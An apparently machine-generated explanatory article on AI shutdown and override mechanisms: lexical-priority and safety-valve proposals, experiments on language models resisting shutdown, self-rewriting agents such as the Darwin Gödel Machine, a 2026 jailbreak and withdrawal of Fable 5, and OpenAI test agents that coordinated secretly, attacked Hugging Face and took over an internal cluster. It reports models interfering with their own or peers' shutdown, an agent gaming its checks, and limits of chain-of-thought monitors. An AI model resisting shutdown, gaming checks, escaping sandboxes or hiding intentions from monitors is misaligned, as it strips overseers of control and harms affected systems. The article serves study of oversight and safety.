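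The rule works here because blocking the switch reduces the crop. If the process that listens for the switch slows the greenhouse software, ending that process could improve the crop in both columns, and an agent following the rule would then prefer to end it. The developer also has to train these preferences into the weights, and as with any trained-in stop, she can test them only on samples.

### Giving the stop command absolute priority

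Benavoli and colleagues accept that an ordinary score cannot make disobedience unacceptable. If the penalty for ignoring a stop command is 100 points, a task worth 101 outweighs it, and any other finite penalty has the same weakness. They would give each option two scores, the first for following the shutdown instruction and the second for the task. Under this rule, called lexical priority, the second score matters only when the first scores are equal, just as the second letter affects alphabetical order only when the first letters match.

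After the command "shut down", no amount of success at the task could justify staying on. After "don't shut down", the first score favours staying on, so the agent has no reason to switch itself off. Benavoli and colleagues say the idea is simple but hard for an agent to learn from people's choices. Perez points out that they also require the surrounding systems to be able to cope with the stop, which is the safe result condition.

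Absolute priority becomes impractical once the agent has to deal with probabilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) mathematically analyses a case with one infinitely bad outcome. The agent first maximises the probability of avoiding that outcome and considers the value of its task only to break ties.

Suppose the bad outcome is missing a stop command. One plan completes a week of useful work but has a one-in-a-billion chance of missing a command because of a network delay. In another plan, the agent sits idle and checks for commands, which halves that chance. The agent must choose to sit idle, however valuable the work is. The designer could tell it to ignore tiny differences in probability, but it might then take so many tiny risks that the total risk becomes large.

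### Shutdown as the agent's main goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an agent the primary goal of being shut down, an idea Goldstein and Robinson had also discussed. If the agent cannot achieve this, it pursues a secondary goal, the useful work its developer wants. A weak agent therefore does the work, while one capable enough to be dangerous switches itself off, much as a safety valve opens at a certain pressure.

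The agent would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The developer makes the outer one as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can escape the inner one quickly. A simple, reliable shutdown button is just outside the inner sandbox. For example, if the worry is unrestricted access to the internet, the developer can set up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox after a single visit and tell the agent about the page. If the worry is manipulation of people, the lock could be puzzles about how other minds work.

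This proposal is meant to solve the problem of triggering a shutdown in time. Nobody has to notice that the agent has become dangerous, and the agent has no reason to hide it. But a badly specified goal could also be dangerous, because the agent might cause great damage to ensure its shutdown, or first create other agents to check that the shutdown had worked. Conitzer would therefore specify the goal as a quick shutdown with little effect on the world. The button must also actually end the program, or the agent might keep gathering resources to press it again.

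Conitzer sketches a proof that developers who use this method will never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test an AI between those two levels before they try a more powerful one.
- That AI will escape and press the button immediately.
- Developers will then stop building stronger AI.

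Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". Perez's main objection is that no engineer can guarantee the last one. A company whose product keeps switching itself off has an obvious incentive to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and each time it does, the system must be more capable to open the valve. Conitzer also worries about the opposite case, where people come to depend on a system that works for years and then finds the way out.

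### Shutdown experiments on language models

These proposals are for agents whose goals a designer can write down. A language model's goals, if it has any, depend on both its training and its instructions, so researchers have to test how it responds to shutdown.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026; first published 2025), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested whether models would interfere with a shutdown that came before they had finished their tasks. They ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, according to Perez. The models differed greatly, but some interfered in up to 97% of runs even when explicitly told not to. A much smaller replication on BlueDot's blog found that OpenAI's o4-mini interfered in about 15% of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow shutdown even if its work was unfinished.

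Schlatter and colleagues also found models consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The system prompt is a standing instruction that is supposed to rank above the user's messages, and developers normally put their most important rules there. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving it strict lexical priority, but this result shows that putting a rule in the system prompt does not by itself give the rule priority.

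Other experiments test how one agent responds when another is shut down. Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026). According to Financial Express, they found interference in 38.3% of multi-agent runs and 8.4% of control runs. Interference was more common when there were more agents and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not eliminate it.

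The agents in these runs had no task that a shutdown would interrupt, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). The researchers had only asked them to examine their surroundings. Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated the interference, but it rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown. Interference was also less common when the setting presented shutdown as routine, or when the agent due for shutdown was unfamiliar.

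The presence of another agent can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, the rate of self-preserving decisions rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash when the scenario included a peer. The models may be reproducing patterns in human writing, where people protect one another. Rogelberg (2026) mentions this explanation in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, in connection with a similar study at two Californian universities.

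The scenarios are artificial, and Perez notes that models often suspect a test, so these percentages should not be read as the chance that an AI system in ordinary use will resist shutdown. In realistic, harmless scenarios that Perez cites, resistance to shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. The experiments also test what a model does when a switch is within its reach, not whether it could reach a well-protected one, although OpenAI's agents did break out of a test environment in July 2026.

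### Ambiguous instructions and fake stop requests

Confusion, rather than resistance, may explain some of these results. A model ordered both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may not be able to tell which order takes precedence, or whether a stop request comes from the operator or from an attacker who has planted text for it to read. Schlatter and colleagues found that clearer instructions changed the results, which gives this explanation some support. But confusion is a less convincing explanation for models that interfered in nearly every run after an explicit instruction not to, and the agents in the study by Knecht and colleagues had no competing task.

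Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind of confusion directly in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a stop request into a recording of an agent at work and logged the model's next response. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. They tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

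Before adding the signature check, they had run a smaller test with plain, unsigned requests. They had also hidden fake stop requests in files and data that the models read during their work. For these requests, stopping was the wrong response. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
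|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Doubt about who sent the request therefore seems to explain much of the failure to stop, at least for most of these models. The comparison is inexact because the version with signatures also named the operator and reminded the model that it could check. When the models had no way to check, those best at ignoring fake requests also tended to ignore more real ones. Perez describes an agent that made the opposite mistake. It shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

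The signature check did not remove every failure. In the recordings of developers' sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. These made up a little under 1% of all responses in that set. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi K3, for example, postponed a verified shutdown, saying it had not yet submitted a completed fix. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reveal the real cause of a response.

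Some ambiguity also remained. One version of the request said that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must stop immediately, and Kimi K3 took this as a reason to apply its fix quickly. In 18.5% of the responses counted as non-compliant in the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but selected the action for postponing, so the true refusal rate was probably lower than the non-compliance rate.

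These tests measure whether a model will stop when asked. An operator can back up the request with a stop outside the model, such as the flag in the loop that produces its text. The software that sets the flag can check the same signature, so a forged message has no effect.

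## Programs that rewrite themselves: the Darwin Gödel Machine

A stop flag works only while the program still reads it, and an agent that edits its own code can remove that step. It need not have any reason to resist shutdown, because an ordinary edit can do it by accident. The greenhouse programmer showed that every path to the valve passed through block S, but she showed it for one version of the program. Suppose she lets a coding agent improve the program, and the agent adds frost protection at the top:

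```
if temperature() < 1:
    open_valve()
    wait(10)
    close_valve()
```

On a cold night the water now runs without passing through S. Her control flow graph was correct for the old program, but the program has since changed. With a program this small, she can redraw the graph and repeat the test in a few minutes. This is harder when a program gains new code while running.

### Code that appears while a program runs

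Many ordinary programs add new code to themselves while running. A web browser receives JavaScript from each site, and its just-in-time compiler translates the most heavily used parts into processor instructions. Those instructions don't exist until the browser runs, so its developers can't map them in advance. An attacker who inserts instructions into a program's memory also adds blocks that are missing from the map.

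Two protections help keep a map valid. The first makes each area of memory writable or executable, never both at once. A program then can't alter its instructions as it runs, and the processor won't run anything the program has written as data. A just-in-time compiler needs a way around this rule because it writes instructions and then runs them.

The second protection, control-flow integrity, covers jumps whose destination the program works out as it runs, for example by looking up an address in a table. It checks the destination before each such jump, because an attacker who changes the address could otherwise send the program somewhere its control-flow graph does not allow. The survey *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016) warns that an attacker needs only one unprotected jump to take over the whole program.

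These checks are hard to apply to newly generated code. *Lockdown* (2014) describes a system that ends any program that generates or modifies code, because it cannot tell an attacker's code from a compiler's. Another system, RockJIT, applies looser rules to generated code. Its designers consider this acceptable if the main program follows stricter rules and the generated code cannot make requests to the operating system.

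Neither protection would have caught the frost lines. If the agent edits the source file and restarts the program, no instruction changes during the run, and every jump follows the new graph, which has a path around S. Many agents are also written in Python, which a program called the interpreter reads and carries out. The processor treats the Python program as data, so the agent's code can change completely while the interpreter's instructions stay the same.

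### An agent that edits its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code to become better at programming. The system keeps a growing archive of variants, and in outline it does this:

```
archive = [first_agent]
repeat 80 times:
    parent = choose_from(archive)
    child = parent.modify(parent)
    score = test(child)
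    if child can still edit code:
        add child and score to archive
```

A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent agent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes the change, and the system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well. The system archives working variants even if they score worse than their parents, because a later change may build on them.

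The chance that the system chooses a variant as a parent is proportional to this weight, where "children" counts only those that can still edit code:

```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(-10 * (score - 0.5)))  *  1 / (1 + children)
```

A variant that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that scores 20% and has no children gets about 0.047, so the system chooses it about half as often. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their own parents.

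The first agent solved 20% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Both the archive and the self-editing contributed. On SWE-bench, a version that kept only the latest agent reached 23%, and one in which the first agent made all the changes reached 39%. Useful changes included a tool for replacing part of a file instead of all of it, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

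The agent could edit its own tools, prompts and workflow, but not the weights of the models it used, the outer loop that chose parents and maintained the archive, the sandbox it ran in, or the time limit on each run. The prompt for proposing improvements advised against infinite loops because they could leave the agent stuck. If a new version contained one anyway, the time limit would still end the run, because the agent could not edit that limit.

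Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents, but report that one agent in a side experiment gamed the checks that produced its score. They suggest researchers explore giving such a system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems let agents edit more of the process that improves them. In the original, the agent could not alter the human-written step that turns a failed task into a proposed change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable in *Hyperagents*. Their system improved about as much as the original on Polyglot, and also at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Some of its agents added a lasting memory and a record of their own performance. The choice of parents, the evaluation and the model weights stayed fixed in the main experiments, but the paper also reports early results from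 making the choice of parents editable. A hyperagent could delete a stop check placed in the proposal step, which the 2025 agent could not have done.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits an agent based on several past attempts at once, or on an attempt by an agent from another lineage. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools during a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This poses a particular problem for overrides, because a developer who inspects each version before it starts would miss a change made during a run.

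Scores have risen since 2025. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% for two later systems on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. The systems used different language models, so the gap does not show which rewriting method is better. The same paper mentions a system that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder for an agent to tailor a change to the test.

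### A stop check after 1,000 rewrites

None of these scores measures how long a stop check would last inside code that an agent keeps editing. Suppose each rewrite leaves the check working with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that it survives *n* rewrites is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Rewrites | Chance that the check still works |
|---|---|
| 80 | 92% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
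| 5,000 | 0.7% |

For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, the check could fail in only about one rewrite in 100,000.

The figure of 0.999 is invented, and the real one could be much lower. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of new agents had basic code-editing ability, although every parent had it. The outer loop tested each new agent for this ability and kept those without it out of the archive. The loop could also test the stop check. If the test caught 99% of failures, a broken check would get through about once in 100,000 rewrites, and the chance of the check surviving 1,000 rewrites would rise to about 99%.

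The calculation also assumes that losing the check does not affect a variant's score. If the check slows the agent down, variants without it may score higher and become parents more often. An agent might keep the check during tests and skip it at other times.

A developer could put the check in a file that the agent cannot edit. The file would survive every rewrite unchanged, but the rest of the program might stop calling it, and the check would then no longer cover what the agent does.

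A switch in an outer process avoids both problems:

```
start_agent(sandbox)
repeat every second:
    if stop_pressed() or time_used() > limit:
        end_everything_in(sandbox)
```

This program is separate from the agent's, and the agent has no permission to change it, so it does not become less reliable with each rewrite. It can still fail if the sandbox has a flaw, and a more capable version of the agent might find a flaw that earlier versions missed. But the developer has to protect only one short program and its sandbox, rather than a thousand versions of a long program. A check inside the agent's own code, like a trained-in stop, is still useful for shutting down cleanly, as long as safety does not depend on it.

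### Proof before each change

Researchers have also tried to make the rewriting itself trustworthy. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a program for its ordinary work and another that searches for proofs. The proofs rest on axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what the machine knows about its surroundings, and its utility function (the formula that scores outcomes).

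The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than carrying on. Carrying on includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so the machine does not automatically accept the first small gain. The proof must also account for every later change the new program might make. One accepted proof therefore covers the whole chain of rewrites, unlike in the survival calculation, where each rewrite added a new risk.

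Whether this protects a stop check depends on the utility function. If the function measures only the greenhouse crop, and nobody is expected to press the switch, deleting the check saves a little computing time and may be a provable improvement. Schmidhuber's machine can also replace its utility function if the new one is provably better as judged by the old one. It can delete its proof searcher too, for example if the best strategy is to repeat one simple action forever.

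The method also misses some useful changes, because Gödel's theorem implies that some have no proof, and a real machine will lack the time to find many of the proofs that exist. The proofs hold only if the axioms are true of the actual machine and its surroundings. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic version would have to prove that a change is probably useful. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove a benefit for most changes. For example, giving an agent another tool may help or confuse the language model, and the only way to find out is to try it. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

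A developer could ask for a much narrower proof, that each new version still reads the switch before opening the valve. A checker could then reject any version without one. Like the Linux verifier, the checker would reject some safe programs. It would also have to sit outside the code that the agent can edit, unlike Schmidhuber's proof searcher.

### Judging changes by present goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent that is free to rewrite itself would choose not to do so harmfully. They compared three kinds of agent. Suppose a greenhouse agent expects a crop worth 10. It can replace its goal with one that awards 100 points whatever happens, after which it would stop watering and the crop would be worth 0:

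| Agent | How it judges the change | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have afterwards | 10 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, without foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing that it will stop watering | 10 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, the ignorant agent is indifferent and might replace its goal by accident, and only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions by its original goal, every later version of it will too. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and the designer does not have to penalise self-modification. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that such an agent would not change its goal if it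 modified itself only for a definite gain. The later proof covers agents however they choose between equally good options.

Under this result, the agent keeps its goal, but it keeps a stop check only if the goal gives it a reason to. If the designer got the goal wrong, the agent will resist attempts to correct it, for the same reason that it refuses to replace the goal on its own.

The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent reaches through its own choices. An operator who takes over and forces a different action could put the agent in a situation outside the guarantee, where a later version may behave badly.

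The most demanding assumption is that the agent knows what its changes will do. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did not, since nearly half of their rewrites produced agents that could not edit code. An agent that judges every change by the right goal can still break its stop check if it misunderstands its own program.

### Who writes and reviews the override code

AI companies also use their own AI systems to rewrite their software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's language model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The 80% figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic could attribute to Claude and excludes scripts and experiments.

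At Anthropic, unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine, engineers still set the goals and direct the work. But the boundary between what the system can and cannot edit is less clear. In the 2025 experiment, the agent could not edit the weights, the outer loop or the sandbox. A company's codebase may contain the programs that train the next model, run the sandboxes and stop a job. Anthropic's figure covers the whole codebase, so it does not show how much of the code for these controls Claude wrote.

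Claude also reviews code, reading each proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so this is a real gain, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them. A model that both writes and reviews a change may also overlook the same mistake twice, which is why a backup controller should differ in design from the program it replaces.

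People have less time to make up for this. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. If total review time had stayed the same, reviewers would have spent an eighth as long on each line.

Override code can be an exception if it is small, as Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be. A company could keep its stop controls in a separate codebase where Claude may suggest changes but only named people can approve them. It could then test a real stop after each change. The same rule would have to cover the scripts that install the controls, because correct code doesn't help on a machine that never receives it. Knight Capital's new code worked on seven servers, but the losses began on an eighth that had not received it.

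## Stopping frontier models in 2026

Even a well-protected stop control helps only if someone uses it on the right system, in time and for a good reason. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its frontier models (the most capable models of the day), and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. In July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shut out a group of intruding AI agents without knowing whose they were. The agents belonged to OpenAI and kept running there for several more days.

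### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

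The government learned of the report and acted on Friday 12 June. Most of these times come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026):

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.
- At 1 p.m., a government caller gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a written directive.
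- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

The directive was an export control, a legal tool for keeping technology from foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

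As a branch in a program, the order would be simple:

```
if user.nationality != "US": refuse
```

But a program can act only on information it has, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It did know which model each request was for, so it refused every request for these two, including those from Americans, whom the order did not mention. Its other models stayed available.

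The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls would make it possible to cut off only users of certain nationalities, but they would not work in every case, because people share accounts and an American company's app may pass on requests from customers abroad.

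Access ended about four and a half hours after the letter arrived, whereas Cloudflare's killswitch took effect within a minute. Much of the delay may have been spent working out what the order required.

### Diverting risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic already had a much finer override on Fable 5. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, examined requests and answers for signs of dangerous work. Perez describes them as diverting requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. In outline, the software around Fable 5 did this:

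```
if classifier(request) == "risky":
    tell the user
    answer = opus_4_8(request)
else:
    answer = fable_5(request)
```

This channel redirects the system instead of halting it. It resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler controller takes over from a more capable one. But the simpler controller in Simplex is proven safe, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 is another large language model and is safer only to the extent that it can do less harm.

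The classifiers make mistakes in both directions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to catch many requests that were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" larger than in any earlier release. Invented numbers show what such a margin costs. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful:

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests diverted |
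|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 90 | 3,000 |
| Large margin | 99 | 30,000 |

The larger margin catches nine more harmful requests and diverts 27,000 more harmless ones. Diverting a request is less disruptive than refusing it, since the user still gets an answer, but it can be a nuisance. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

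A large margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the classifier may only get answers to the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. Anthropic classed Amazon's method as this kind of jailbreak. A more serious jailbreak unlocks one kind of harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, although Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

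The company had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but it offered a test that others can repeat. It gave the same tasks to less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit. If these results hold, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder an attacker who had access to any of the other models. The government gave no specific account of its concern, so outsiders can't judge whether it knew of something worse.

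### A return in stages

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also diverted more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test, so the classifier may do more to restore the boundary around Fable 5 than to deny anyone the capability.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. By the next day Fable 5 had been offline for 15 days, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). At first, many subscribers could use only half their weekly usage on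 Fable 5.

Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of return, in which evidence has to support each step. The episode also did not settle when a jailbreak justifies a stop. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The ratings would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A shared scale could make decisions to stop a model less arbitrary, although some of the companies drafting it would have their own models assessed with it.

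### Who stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of its usual safeguards off. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to the later investigations that Perez cites. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) show how little each company knew when it acted:

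| Date | Who | Action | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The signs, but not what they would lead to |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | Began repairing an internal service after an outage, which also wiped the message board | The leaders of the response did not know about the board |
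| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Shut out the intruder, revoked passwords and rebuilt machines | An AI agent system was responsible, but not which model or whose |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Began stopping the test runs | An alert had shown unusual account activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents | The source of the attack |

The repair in early July accidentally interrupted the agents. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. The main attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data were affected, according to Fortune (2026).

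Hugging Face controlled the machines under attack, so it could stop the intrusion without identifying the source, but only on those machines. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Perez describes this as a general difficulty with AI agents, since stopping their activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere. OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, but for most of that period nobody responsible knew they had a reason to.

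Hugging Face also ran into other companies' overrides. It first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with commercial AI models, but they blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. It then used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, running on its own machines.

### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alert

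OpenAI already had software that might have raised the alarm. Its chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and look for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many large training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not the tests in July, so the failure was in what was monitored rather than in the mechanism for stopping the model.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have been at least nine days before the alert of 19 July. The claim is plausible, since some agents wrote openly that they were attacking an outside company. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the agents after a team saw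 warning signs in May.

In a test built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, neither of which was present in the July tests.

OpenAI has since required chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. According to Fortune (2026), the monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In OpenAI's own account, the second deadline applies to the most severe alerts.

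The main change is that an unexplained alert now leads to a pause by default, so staff no longer need to understand what the agents are doing before stopping them. Knight Capital's technicians, by contrast, looked for the fault while their program kept trading.

Software can still do a lot in an hour. If the 17,000 events at Hugging Face had been spread evenly over three days, about 240 would have occurred each hour. The procedure also relies on someone answering the alert. A timer that paused the run unless a person cancelled the timer would work even if nobody answered.

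OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. False alarms are one reason not to automate every alert. If a monitor watched 10,000 runs a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, an automatic rule would pause ten healthy runs daily. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can also miss real problems, because that reasoning does not always reflect what determines the model's behaviour. Fortune reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI acknowledged this risk and said the company designs its training to avoid teaching models to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

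### What a provider's switch cannot reach

The models that Anthropic and OpenAI stopped ran on computers controlled by the companies themselves or by partners who would comply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists distributed systems among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough, along with people's dependence on AI and the difficulty of detecting a problem.

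A provider cannot stop copies of a model running on other people's machines. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which works as long as nobody else has a copy. The developer of GLM-5.2 cannot stop its model this way because other people have the weights. This benefited Hugging Face, which could use the model in its investigation without the developer being able to interrupt it, but it also means the developer could not interrupt an attacker using the same model.

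Withdrawing a model also need not stop an agent that uses it. The harness holds the agent's instructions, its record of the work so far and its passwords, and it can send all of this to another model:

```
for model in [fable_5, rival_model, local_copy]:
    if available(model):
        return model(task, history)
```

Developers write such loops so that an outage at one company does not stop their product. On 12 June, an agent with this harness would have switched to the second model on its list and kept working. It might have done the job less well, but only the person running the harness could have stopped it.

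Finally, stopping an agent does not undo what it has already started on other machines, and any password it has stolen still works. This is why Hugging Face had to revoke passwords and rebuild machines as well as shut the agents out.

Organisations that run agents can close some of these gaps. In interim advice on 20 August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told them not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or harness, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also said they should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting both its network access and its connection to the model. If they cut only the connection to one model, the loop above could still switch to the next.

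The NCSC also recommends blocking network connections by default, making a named person responsible for each agent's operation, giving each agent its own identity, and using passwords and keys that expire quickly. Separate identities let staff revoke one agent's access without affecting anyone else's, and quick expiry limits how long a stolen password or key is useful. The CIR Magazine article *NCSC* describes the emergency control as an ability to "pull the plug". The advice is not binding, and the NCSC is still preparing formal guidance.

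### Chips that stop without a renewed licence

A chip could apply the principle of a short-lived key to computation itself. It would work only while it held a valid licence, and someone would have to keep renewing the licence:

```
allowance = 0
challenge = random_number()
repeat:
    if valid_licence_received(challenge):
        allowance = allowance + 1,000,000
        challenge = random_number()
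    if allowance > 0:
        do one unit of work
        allowance = allowance - 1
```

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design along these lines. The licensing authority signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. Each licence is valid only for the chip's latest random challenge, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. Thousands of separate blocks throughout each chip would make this check, so that disabling a few would not unlock the rest of the chip.

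An ordinary stop flag fails if someone blocks the stop signal, but a chip that cannot receive a licence renewal stops when its current licence expires. The licence also covers copied weights and substitute models, because it applies to the chip, whatever model is running. For the same reason, it would stop a hospital's software along with a dangerous agent on the same chip. It is also slow, since a chip with a weekly licence may run for up to a week after the authority decides to stop it.

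No developer can rely on this yet. Petrie's design uses standard circuit components, but it is for future chips and would not affect those already in use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that many commercial chips already have much of the necessary technology, which is used, for example, to ensure that a phone runs only approved software. They thought it would need stronger protection to withstand a determined owner with physical access to the chip.

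### What the law requires

The withdrawal of Fable 5 relied on an export control because the United States had no law made for stopping AI systems. An executive order signed the week before the directive did not specify who may order a halt, and it expressly did not create mandatory licensing for new models, as Perez notes. When the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 that summer, OpenAI complied under protest on the basis of voluntary agreements.

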